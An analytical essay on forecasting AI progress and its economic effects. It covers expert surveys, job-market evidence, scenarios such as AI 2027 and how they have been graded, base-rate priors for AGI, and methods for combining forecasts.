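| Slow | Half of freelance coding jobs that take a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance coding jobs that take five days; drive taxis anywhere people can drive | 47% | 42% | 41% |
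| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks better than people; years of research in months or days | 14% | 13% | 18% |

They also forecast the US economy, both overall and under each scenario. The table gives their medians for 2050. Growth is the yearly average over the preceding five years, and participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

| Group | Growth, overall | Growth, if rapid | Participation, overall | Participation, if rapid |
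|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Reports of the survey sometimes give growth in the rapid scenario as 4%, which is the median for economists and AI specialists combined. Either figure would be high for a rich country today, but US growth averaged 4.06% from 1951 to 1973. Even one extra percentage point of growth a year compounds, and by 2050 the economy is 25% larger in the economists' rapid scenario than in their overall forecast.

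The possibility of rapid progress hardly affects the economists' overall forecast, because they think it is unlikely and would add only about one percentage point to growth. If their medians are treated as averages, doubling the probability from 14% to 28% raises the overall growth forecast from 2.5% to about 2.7%. Consistent with this, when the LEAP panel took a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey, but the economic forecasts were much the same.

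Karger and colleagues estimate that AI accounts for about 10 million of the jobs lost by 2050 in the rapid scenario. Labour force participation falls by 7 points in that scenario, from 62% in February 2026, but it also falls by 2.8 points in the slow scenario, mostly because the population is ageing. Applied to 270 million people aged 16 and over, the 4.2-point difference comes to about 11 million, which they round down. This is a rough estimate of AI's effect, since the two scenarios would probably differ in more than the speed of AI progress.

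Economists expect unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario, perhaps because people who give up looking for work don't count as unemployed. They expect the share of output that goes to workers to fall from 55% to 45% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, up from 71%. But they expect median household income to rise from about $81,000 to $100,000 after inflation.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that these forecasts may lean too heavily on the past, because the survey prominently displayed historical data next to the questions. They also acknowledge that their sample may not include the people with the most extreme views about AI.

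### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

Karger and colleagues divide up the variance of the forecasts, or how widely they are spread, to find out what forecasters disagree about. An appendix illustrates the method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects growth of 8% if it happens and 2% if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it a 10% chance and expects growth of 6% and 2.4%. Both are unsure about growth within each scenario, with a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points if progress is rapid and 0.6 if it isn't.

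Now pick one of the two at random and draw a growth rate from that person's forecast. The chance of drawing the rapid scenario is 25%. Expected growth is 7.6% in that scenario, closer to A's figure because A thinks it more likely, and 2.24% otherwise. The gap of 5.36 points between the scenarios contributes a variance of

0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36² = 5.39

That is 89% of the total variance of 6.05. Part of the 5.39 exists because each forecaster is unsure which scenario will happen, and part because A and B give different probabilities. The remaining variance, within the scenarios, divides in the same way:

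| Source of variance | A and B | Economists, growth in 2030 | Economists, participation in 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Own uncertainty about the economy in a given scenario | 8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the economy in a given scenario | 3% | 16.1% | 39.7% |

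A and B disagree mainly about AI. Among the real economists, disagreement about the economy in a given scenario contributes about fifty times as much to the spread of growth forecasts as disagreement about AI progress. Both contribute less than each economist's own uncertainty.

The result depends on how much difference the economists think AI makes to growth. Disagreement about AI progress contributes the variance of the forecasters' probabilities times the square of the growth gap between scenarios. For A and B, that is 0.0225 × 5.36², or 0.65. With the same probabilities of 40% and 10% but a gap of one point, the contribution would be only 0.02. Most of the economists expect a small gap, so even strong disagreement about AI progress could not account for much of the spread in their growth forecasts. Karger and colleagues also capped growth forecasts at 10% when they pooled them, which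 reduces the influence of anyone who expects explosive growth.

Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham, who concludes the opposite: "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." The published forecasts support this. Acemoglu considers AI much like today's, while Korinek and Suh assume that AI will automate everything. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) similarly attributes the huge range of estimates largely to AI researchers expecting AGI while most economists do not.

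Both conclusions can be right because they are about different groups. Different assumptions about AI explain much of the gap between 0.07 points and 30%, but economists who imagine the same broad scenario still disagree about its effect on growth. The survey can't show what economists would forecast if AI could do every task, because people still do some of the work even in its rapid scenario. A fourth scenario with full automation would be a better test. If economists still forecast growth of 4%, their disagreement with Korinek and Suh would clearly be about economics.

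### Revenue has grown faster than GDP

AI companies' revenue has exceeded most forecasts, and OpenAI and Anthropic had combined revenue of more than $100 billion a year by July 2026. The national figures in Karger and colleagues' survey, which run to early 2026, show no comparable change. The US economy grew by an average of 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025, and labor force participation fell from 62.6% in January 2025 to 62.0% in February 2026, in line with its long decline.

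These facts are compatible because $100 billion is only about 0.3% of US GDP. AI's contribution to GDP is smaller still, since some customers are abroad, some have cut other spending to pay for AI, and AI companies buy imported equipment. If revenue tripled two more times, it would reach $900 billion, or 3% of today's GDP, and would be much harder to miss. But revenue can understate AI's benefits, because a firm that pays $1,000 for AI may save far more.

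Marginal Revolution's *AI is everywhere but in the productivity statistics…* (2025) quotes a paper claiming that AI already shows up in the productivity figures. According to the paper, software and software research account for half of the 2% average yearly growth in US labour productivity from 2017 to 2024, and half of the 1.2-point rise from the 2012–2017 growth rate. But the period starts five years before ChatGPT, and most software is not AI. Marginal Revolution reasonably questions what the paper means by "AI".

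### Young workers

The clearest sign of an effect on jobs is among people starting their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in 2025 that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 13% relative to other work. Older workers in the same occupations saw little effect. Karger and colleagues report that wages in these jobs rose, which suggests that firms were employing fewer but more experienced people.

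An effect of this size could easily go unnoticed in total employment. If young people in highly exposed jobs made up 2% of all workers, a 13% fall in their employment would reduce total employment by about 0.26%, even if none of the people affected found other work.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but it was not strongly linked to whether their employers had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing these workers, we would expect firms that use it to have cut more jobs than other firms. The Danish result suggests that something else, such as weaker demand, may have caused at least part of the decline. AI could still have contributed, because a firm that hasn't adopted it might stop hiring juniors in anticipation of doing so, or lose business to a rival that already has.

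AI may be reducing entry-level hiring in some occupations, but later evidence has not settled the question and does not show that AI has caused widespread job losses. A 2026 study by Davis found that employment in the sectors most exposed to AI had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, while wages there had not fallen. A 2025 study by Gimbel and colleagues found that the overall mix of occupations was broadly stable.

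### Amodei's unemployment forecast

In 2025, Amodei suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% by 2030. That deadline hasn't passed, and the forecast will be hard to score even when it does, because "could" doesn't indicate how likely he thinks this is.

The American labour force is about 167 million people, and unemployment was about 4% at the start of 2025. A rate of 10% would mean about 10 million more unemployed people, and 20% about 27 million more. Amodei's lower figure is therefore close to the number of job losses that Karger and colleagues attribute to AI in the rapid scenario, but twenty years earlier. The economists in their study gave a median forecast of 5% unemployment in 2030, or 6% if progress is rapid. The standard deviation of their overall forecasts was about 2.5 points, which implies only a few per cent chance that unemployment will reach 10%.

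An ordinary recession could also push unemployment above 10%, so that alone would not prove Amodei right. The evidence that AI was the cause would be much stronger if output kept growing while jobs disappeared, if firms that use AI cut more jobs than similar firms that don't, and if the losses spread from young workers to experienced ones. Falling wages in occupations exposed to AI would also support it.

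The unemployment rate could also understate job losses, because it excludes people who aren't looking for work. If 10 million people lost their jobs and all stopped looking, unemployment would stay close to 4%, while labor force participation would drop from 62% to about 58%. Amodei's unemployment forecast would then be wrong even though his warning about jobs was largely right.

Low unemployment in 2026 is only weak evidence against a forecast of job losses by 2030, particularly if most of those losses were expected to come from more capable AI. Stronger evidence would be employment holding up through several years in which firms widely used AI that could do most office work at a lower cost than people. If AI never becomes that capable, the forecast will still have failed, but economists will have learned little about what such AI would do to jobs.

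## Scenarios and the range of plausible futures

A scenario joins forecasts of AI's abilities, takeoff and employment into a single story with dates. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, whose models do more and more of its research until they are far more capable than people. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first few months, asked what would happen next, and continued until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started again many times. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, took comments from more than 100 people and added a second ending in which developers slow down.

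In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the team saw no good scenarios that played events all the way through. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo says that writing out every step can expose a gap in a story that sounded plausible, or show that a crazy-sounding one has no gap. It can also raise new questions. Kokotajlo only thought to ask how chatbots would learn to talk about their own feelings, and what companies would train them to say, while he was writing an earlier scenario.

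A scenario describes one possible future without claiming that everything in it will happen. Kokotajlo tells Collier that a full story is "way less likely to be true" than a few specific claims. *AI 2027* also describes faster progress than its authors expected on balance. Co-author Scott Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten that readers treat it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario, meaning that about four in five of the futures they imagined were slower.

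### Why detail makes a story less likely

Suppose a scenario has ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of happening. The chance that all ten happen is 0.9^10, or 35%. With twenty such steps, it is 12%. Steps in a real scenario usually depend on each other, so the true figure can be higher, but it can never exceed the probability of the least likely step. Adding a detail to a scenario therefore never raises its probability.

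Even the most likely story can be very improbable. Suppose that at each of ten points events can go three ways, with chances of 50%, 25% and 25%. The path that takes the likeliest option every time is the most likely path, but its chance is only 0.1%. A reader of *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) compares this to a picture in which every pixel has a 51% chance of being black. The most likely picture is all black, but almost all the pictures this produces are about half white. Lifland replied that the team didn't always choose the likeliest option, because they expected the future to contain surprises. For example, they thought it more likely than not that some research breakthrough would happen, though not any particular one, so they put a couple into the story.

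Choosing the most likely duration for every step also makes the final date too early. Suppose a milestone needs five steps in a row, and each has a 50% chance of taking three months, a 30% chance of taking six and a 20% chance of taking twelve. If every step takes its most likely time, the milestone arrives after 15 months, but the chance of that is only 3%. The median is 27 months, because a step can take up to nine months longer than its most likely time but can't take less.

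People tend to find detailed stories more believable than simple ones. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman questioned 115 professional forecasters. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, because it is one of the ways the first could happen. Yet the second group's average estimate was 0.47% and the first group's was 0.14%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

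The same thing can happen to someone who reads a vivid account of an AI takeover. The reader can reasonably find a takeover more likely afterwards if the account describes a route they hadn't known of, but it is a mistake to give that story a higher probability than a takeover by any route at all. A reader can check for this by first estimating the chance of a takeover, then estimating what share of that chance belongs to the path in the story.

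### Two earlier scenarios

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in August 2021, over a year before ChatGPT came out. It describes models that write notes to themselves before answering, now called chain of thought, and then groups of AI agents that check each other's work. It predicts training runs costing over $100 million and hundreds of millions of people talking to chatbots by 2026, though the real number was already higher by then. It also predicts that AI will not yet have raised GDP growth.

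*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades its claims about 2022 to 2024:

| Year | Right | Partly right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| **Total** | **19** | **9** | **7** |

That is 54% fully right, or 67% with half credit for the partial ones. The share fully right falls from 78% in the first year to 44% in the third, as expected when each year of the story builds on the last. The grader spent about an hour and relied mostly on intuition, so another grader could easily change several of the scores. Still, very few people in 2021 wrote predictions this specific that came so close.

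The claims about software are more accurate than those about chip factories. Kokotajlo expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He also expected companies to build agents by training language models on video games, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. He told Collier that he should have done more rough arithmetic on the business side, since a model that plays video games is very expensive to run and would bring in little revenue.

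*Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, is more an argument than a story. It forecasts AGI by 2027, trillion-dollar computing clusters, and an arms race between the United States and China. *How did Leo do* (2026) found in March that many of the essay's predictions were holding up. Claude did most of that analysis. Readers then corrected its figure for Anthropic's revenue and pointed out that it had neglected the race with China, which is central to Aschenbrenner's essay.

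Investment in AI has grown even faster than Aschenbrenner projected. His clearest miss was on open models, which anyone can download. He expected them to fade as leading companies kept their methods secret, but in mid-2026 the best ones were only about three to six months behind those companies' models. This weakens his case for treating the methods as state secrets, although a lead of a few months could matter a lot if progress becomes very fast. It is too early to judge his forecasts of AGI in 2027 and of a US government project to build it by 2027 or 2028. His success on investment is weak evidence for either, because someone who expects AI to disappoint can also expect companies to spend enormous sums first.

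### Grading AI 2027

Lifland and Kokotajlo grade *AI 2027* by estimating how fast each quantity has moved compared with the scenario. A pace of 1x matches the scenario, and 0.5x is half as fast. *AI 2027* predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a rise of 2.5 points instead of 13, which is a pace of about 0.2x.

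| Quantity | Scenario | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18bn | about $20bn |
| Leading AI company worth $500bn | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over other US companies, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| China's lag behind the best US models, mid-2026 | about 6 months | about 4 months |
| China begins to nationalise AI research | mid-2026 | has not happened |

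Lifland and Kokotajlo's overall estimate in February 2026 was 65%, but the figure depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power, which was mostly on pace. They averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

A hypothetical case shows why the two methods differ. Suppose all seven predictions about computing power are on pace, while the other eight, two in each of four categories, are at half pace. Averaging over predictions gives 73%, while averaging over categories gives 60%. Lifland and Kokotajlo prefer categories because they care more about what AI can do than about how many chips companies own. Their preference is reasonable, but the choice of method changes the projected dates. The scenario's most dramatic year begins in January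 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that year's events would begin in December 2027, and at 84%, in May 2027.

The choice of which forecast to compare with reality matters just as much. METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the team's 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the path in the team's published graph, which contained an error.

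In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised the overall estimate to 70–90%. They also removed the old benchmark predictions and some of the old predictions about computing power from the list, which may explain some of the rise. Their biggest error was on public concern about AI, which grows in the scenario but did not grow in the survey they chose. A commenter on the update suggested leaving this measure out, because AI improves at the same speed whether or not the public notices. That is a fair point about timelines, but people who decide what to exclude after seeing the results will tend to exclude their failures, so it would be better to settle the list in advance.

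Estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research have moved from far behind the scenario to ahead of it. In February the speed-up scored 17%. A member of the scenario's team explained in a comment at Second Thoughts that the score was low mainly because the team had since lowered its estimate of the speed-up in April 2025. In November, Lifland and colleagues used METR's study of Anthropic to calculate that the speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Nobody can observe the speed-up directly, so the reversal reflects new estimates as well as real change.

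### Technology has been easier to predict than politics

*Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) argues that both of Kokotajlo's scenarios predicted technology well but politics and culture badly. In the 2021 story, effective AI propaganda becomes widespread and the internet splits into separate systems for different political and religious groups. In *AI 2027*, China merges its AI companies' research from mid-2026, but in reality DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete.

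Kokotajlo's explanation of the propaganda forecast suggests why politics is harder to forecast. In 2021 he thought American technology companies were using content moderation to push public debate to the left, and he assumed they would do the same with AI until conservatives built their own platforms. Instead, Elon Musk bought Twitter and several companies moved towards Donald Trump. One purchase or election can reverse a political trend, whereas a trend in computing power continues as long as many companies keep investing. Kokotajlo also says the effect of propaganda is very hard to measure, so he may have been less wrong than he appears.

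The pattern is real but has exceptions. The 2021 scenario correctly included a political event, a fight over chip exports to China, though it placed the fight in 2024 instead of 2022. It was also wrong about a technological matter, chip factories. The evidence comes largely from one author. If Nardo is right, though, good past forecasts of AI's abilities are little help in predicting whether governments will slow AI down, and the AI Futures Project's models take the political response as given.

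Readers can also find too many matches between a scenario and the news. FutureSearch, a forecasting group that worked on the timelines for *AI 2027* and expected slower progress, compares the scenario with real events in its *AI 2027 Update* (2026). In one good parallel, the scenario's model becomes a skilled hacker as a by-product of learning to code, and Anthropic reported the same of its Mythos model. In a much looser one, "AI safety sympathizers" lose influence or their jobs in 2027, which FutureSearch compares with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A long story contains hundreds of details that could resemble the news that loosely. FutureSearch concedes that it can't measure how many details were right, and it moved its median for superhuman coders by only one year, from 2032 to 2031.

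### Five futures that people still defend

**Progress could plateau** if investors stop paying for it. *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, from the think tank Centre for Future Generations, offers one such scenario as a possibility, not a forecast. In it, businesses take years to fit AI into their work, the promised economic transformation doesn't arrive, and private funding for huge new training facilities disappears. An early sign would be several quarters of falling investment in data centres, along with a longer doubling time for time horizons. Neither has appeared, and AI companies' fast-growing revenue makes a funding collapse less likely than it looked in 2025. Progress might continue even if the largest training runs stopped growing. Lifland and Kokotajlo guessed in February, with very wide uncertainty, that no company had substantially exceeded the computing power used for GPT-4.5 a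 year earlier, yet models had kept improving.

**Steady progress with slow adoption.** Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to keep improving while organisations take decades to change how they work. OpenAI's own research gives this view some support, since it found no correlation between companies' AI use and their revenue per employee (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s 69-page report on ChatGPT enterprise adoption doesn’t address the biggest question*). The finding is only an early sign, because companies that use a lot of AI differ from others in many ways, and savings can raise profit without raising revenue. The evidence would be much stronger if the same companies still showed no gain after several years of heavy use.

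**Rapid capability with economic bottlenecks.** Jones and Tonetti argue that AI could become extremely capable and still add only a few percentage points to growth, because the tasks left to people would hold output back. If they are right, the price of work that AI does should fall sharply, spending should shift to work it can't do, and total output should rise only moderately. Kokotajlo complains to Collier that economists who rule out growth above 10% a year because it has no precedent would also have ruled out the Industrial Revolution. Collier replies that at almost any moment in history it was correct to predict that no such revolution was about to happen. Both points are true, so precedent can't settle the argument.

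**Rapid takeoff.** Christiano and the AI Futures Project expect AI to take over AI research and greatly speed it up, perhaps in 2027. The sign to watch for is a second jump in pace without a matching jump in computing power. Mowshowitz is less confident, but thinks it is clearly a mistake to give superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance.

**A deliberate slowdown.** Governments could slow AI development. In 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction, so its publication isn't evidence that a slowdown is likely. A law or agreement that makes a company postpone a training run would be a more useful early sign than speeches in favour of caution, which are much easier to make.

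These futures overlap. A takeoff inside AI companies could coexist for a while with slow adoption everywhere else, and a frightening takeoff is one of the more likely causes of a slowdown. Mowshowitz warns against both plans that need more time than a fast takeoff would allow and plans that fail if the crucial events don't happen in 2027.

### How experts divide their probability

In April and May 2026 the LEAP panel forecast how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute used the Technological Richter Scale, on which the writer Nate Silver ranks technologies by their effect on society. These are the average probabilities, with the bottom row calculated as the remainder:

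| Impact by 2040 | Comparable to | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 10, technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |
| Level 9, technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| Level 8, technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| Level 7 or lower | Credit cards, or less | 30% | 34.5% |

The experts give each level of impact less than a 40% chance. They think AI is most likely to matter about as much as electricity, but by their own figures, a scenario based on that level is nearly twice as likely to be wrong about the size of the impact as right. They give a combined 35% to an impact on the scale of agriculture or greater, and almost as much to one no bigger than that of credit cards.

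Forecasts have moved towards larger effects since the panel first answered the question in mid-2025. Among people who answered both times, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The share of these experts whose single most likely level was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%. Many experts who share a most likely level still give most of their probability to other levels, so this rise does not by itself show that experts are converging on one future.

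## Combining evidence into one probability distribution

A forecaster who takes several of these futures seriously still has to decide how likely each one is. A sensible first step is to find a base rate from similar past cases. The forecaster can then adjust it using trends, models and other people's views.

AGI has never happened, so using its past frequency as a forecast would give it a probability of zero, which is absurd. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which he applied to the question of whether the sun will rise tomorrow, avoids this problem by adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. After n failures and no successes, the rule gives the next trial a 1/(n + 2) chance of success.

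AI research is usually dated from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. At the end of 2026 the field will have gone 70 years without AGI, so the rule gives a chance of 1/72, or 1.4%, for 2027. The chance that all four years to 2030 pass without AGI is

71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 × 74/75 = 71/75 = 94.7%

which leaves about 5% for AGI by the end of 2030.

That 5% depends on when the counting starts and what counts as a trial. If the count starts in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain became affordable, there are only 26 failures and the probability rises to 13%. A trial could also be defined as a doubling of all the AI research ever done. If that total has doubled ten times and will double twice more by 2030, the rule gives 2/13, or 15%.

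### A less optimistic starting point

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applies Laplace's rule to AGI and explains why the result is too high. In 1956 the rule would have given a 50% chance of AGI in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, or 99% within ten years if each trial were a month instead of a year. A forecaster in 1956 would have known that ambitious research projects rarely succeed in their first year.

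Davidson keeps Laplace's method but replaces the initial 50% with a lower first-trial probability, based on history and common sense. If it is 1/N, the yearly chance after n failures is 1/(N + n). Davidson calls the result a semi-informative prior. A prior is a forecast made before looking at the more specific evidence, and this one deliberately ignores how AI works and how close it is to AGI. Applied to the four years from 2027 to 2030, the formula gives these chances of AGI:

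| First-trial probability | Counting from 1945 | Counting from 1956 | Counting from 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 4.7% | 5.3% | 12.9% |
| 1/100 | 2.2% | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| 1/300 (Davidson's central value) | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| 1/1000 | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The starting date hardly matters in the lower rows, because someone who always expected AGI to be hard learns little from years of failure. Seventy years without AGI cut the yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/72 in Laplace's version, but only from 1/300 to 1/370 in Davidson's central case. Within this framework, a very low forecast must therefore come mainly from a belief that AGI was extremely hard from the start.

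Another input, the number of virtual successes, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. The formula above uses one, so a century of failure lowers a first-trial probability of 1/100 to 1/200. With ten virtual successes, it falls only to 1/110. Using ten would suit someone who had many close precedents and was already confident about how hard AGI is.

The choice of what counts as a trial makes more difference. Davidson's central estimate in 2021 for AGI by 2036 was 4% if each calendar year is a trial, 8% if each 1% increase in total research is one, and 15% if each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system is one. The last two are higher because Davidson expected research and computing power to grow quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain an unusually large number of trials. A weighted average of the three, with a 10% initial weight on AGI being impossible,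 gave 8%. Other inputs that Davidson found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%.

### Which past cases resemble AI?

The first-trial probability has to come from a reference class, a group of past cases similar enough to AGI to be a guide. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) warns that the choice of class makes a very large difference to the final numbers. Davidson uses four:

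| Reference class | Evidence | First-trial probability | Davidson's view of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field set out to build | 11 successes, with a median time of 75 years | 1/300 (cautious) to 1/50 (optimistic) | Most informative |
| Technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | About ten projects, with less than half a success expected in ten years | Below 1/100 | Weakly informative |
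| Technologies that transformed work and society | Perhaps two in history | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Famous mathematical conjectures | Yearly chance of a solution | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson thinks AGI least resembles the reference class with the best data. The closest match is a list of 11 successes, which is seriously biased because it omits the fields that failed. Davidson tries to correct for this, but nobody knows how many failures the list should include.

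A base rate is also reliable only while whatever produces the events stays roughly the same. The rate of 1/170 comes from years when people solved conjectures with little help from AI. In 2026 AI solved hundreds of open problems, so the old rate is no longer a good guide even to mathematics. Using it now would be a mistake similar to the one LEAP panellists made with the Millennium problems.

The claim that this time is different is a stronger reason to depart from a base rate when a measured change supports it. Anyone can make the claim, and the founders of AI would have made it in 1957. Computing power did become cheaper, but Simon's forecasts were still wrong. AI that does day-long software tasks is stronger evidence than falling computing prices because it bears directly on the ability being forecast.

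A reader of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* makes the more basic objection that a "first trial" for AGI has no clear meaning, so the whole framework is useless. Giving 1957 the same underlying chance of AGI as 2027 is certainly unrealistic. Davidson also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. Their yearly chances were much lower than the simple version's in the early decades but later came within a factor of two of it, because the models treat the number of remaining steps as unknown.

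The framework's more important limitation is that it leaves out evidence from current AI systems. In 2021 Davidson thought this made its near-term forecasts too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI, but it could now make them too low. A base rate of 1–5% by 2030 is a reasonable starting point, but it needs to be adjusted for what current systems can do.

### Mixing models

Suppose a forecaster has three models of when AGI will arrive. One extends the recent trend in time horizons and gives 60% by 2030. Another includes feedback from AI research but also a shortage of computing power, and gives 20%. The third is Laplace's base rate, at 5%. The forecaster thinks the chances that each is the right model are 50%, 30% and 20%:

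0.5 × 60% + 0.3 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 37%

The right forecast for someone who doesn't know which model to believe is 37%, even though none of the models gives that figure. The weights matter at least as much as the details of each model. If the forecaster raises the weight on the trend from 50% to 70% and shrinks the other two weights in proportion, the forecast becomes 46%.

Mixing also changes the spread of dates. Suppose one model has an average date of 2029, another has 2039, and both have a standard deviation of two years. With equal weights, the variance of the mixture is the average variance within the models plus the variance between their averages:

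2² + 5² = 29

The standard deviation is therefore 5.4 years. Each model's 80% interval is about 5 years wide, but the mixture's is 13. Someone who averaged the two dates and kept the narrow interval would announce 2034, give or take a few years. Yet the mixture gives only about a 2% chance that AGI arrives within a year of 2034. (A mixture can still be narrower than its widest component, for instance if most of the weight is on a precise model.)

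A model's own interval reflects only the variation in its inputs and takes its structure as given. Until 2026, the AI Futures Project's model left out the time it takes to train a new AI system after researchers find a better method. Running the model thousands of times with different inputs could not have revealed this omission. Adding the training time lowered the model's probability of a very fast takeoff.

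### Allowing for unknown errors

No collection of models is complete, so many forecasters also adjust for errors they haven't identified. The model behind *AI 2027* gave a median of December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a somewhat stronger milestone than the Automated Coder. Lifland's own median was 2030 because he suspected the model had unknown faults. In August 2026 he thought 2030 looked more accurate than the model's date. He still moved the newer model's dates later, but by less, because the group had tested that model much more thoroughly.

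The newer model, with Halstead's inputs, gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Halstead didn't break the adjustment down, but it is equivalent to a mixture. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model is about right and a 20% chance that it is badly wrong. If it is badly wrong, the chance of an Automated Coder is 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035. Then

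0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 20% = 60%

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%

Writing the adjustment this way lets other people dispute each part separately. A critic might accept a one-in-five chance that the model is wrong but ask why the milestone would then come so much later.

Halstead set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of the model's runs, to allow for delays that the model leaves out. He also capped takeoff at two, five or ten years in many runs, to allow for automated hardware research, which the model also leaves out.

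The finance executives and I. J. Good gave ranges that were far too narrow, which is a good reason to make such allowances. A wider range keeps a forecaster from trusting a calculation too much just because it is tidy.

But allowing for unknown error can also give a forecaster an excuse never to learn. Someone who said "ten to a hundred years" in 2016 and still says it in 2026 may be properly cautious, or may have ignored ten years of evidence. An allowance that always makes the date later is also suspicious. Most forecasts of AI benchmarks since 2022 have underestimated progress, so an unnoticed error could just as well mean the date should be earlier.

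Scores can help to tell the difference. Cutting a forecast from 70% to 60% lowers its log score by 0.15 if the event happens and raises it by 0.29 if it doesn't, so the cut improves the score on average when the true chance is below about 65%. A forecaster can record both the model's figure and the adjusted one, and shrink the adjustment if it keeps making the score worse. Lifland's smaller adjustment to a better-tested model follows the same principle. His view that 2030 was the better date is weaker evidence, though, because neither date has passed.

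### Combining people

In the XPT, the median of the participants' forecasts was somewhat more accurate than a single participant's. But different ways of combining forecasts can give very different answers.

Suppose Ana gives AGI by 2030 a 2% chance and Ben gives it 50%. The mean is 26%, and with only two people the median is too. A third method uses odds. Ana's odds are 1 to 49 and Ben's are 1 to 1. The geometric mean multiplies the two and takes the square root, which gives odds of 1 to 7, or 12.5%. The difference between the median and the other methods appears when a third person joins:

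| Forecasts | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, 50% | 26% | 26% | 12.5% |
| 2%, 10%, 50% | 20.7% | 10% | 11.6% |
| 0.1%, 10%, 50% | 20.0% | 10% | 4.6% |

When the lowest forecast falls from 2% to 0.1%, the mean barely changes and the median doesn't change, but the geometric mean falls by more than half. This sensitivity is an advantage if the person who says 0.1% knows something the others don't, and a serious weakness if that person is careless. A single forecast of 0% would make the geometric mean zero.

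The geometric mean of odds also gives the same result whether forecasts are updated before or after they are combined, provided the new evidence multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Suppose it should triple them. Ana's odds become 3 to 49 and Ben's 3 to 1, and their geometric mean rises from 1 to 7 to 3 to 7, which is also triple. Averaging probabilities lacks this property. Updating Ana and Ben separately and then averaging gives 40%, while averaging first and then updating gives 51%.

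*My current best guess on how to aggregate forecasts* recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default because it beat both the mean and the median in two large tests. In one of them, Ville Satopää and colleagues pooled answers from 1,300 forecasters on 69 geopolitical questions. The other covered about 850 questions on Metaculus, with these Brier scores:

| Method | All forecasts count equally | Recent forecasts count more |
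|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.117 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Mean | 0.138 | 0.122 |

Giving more weight to recent forecasts helped more than any change of method. Because AI changes so quickly, dropping last year's answers may be the most useful step in combining forecasts.

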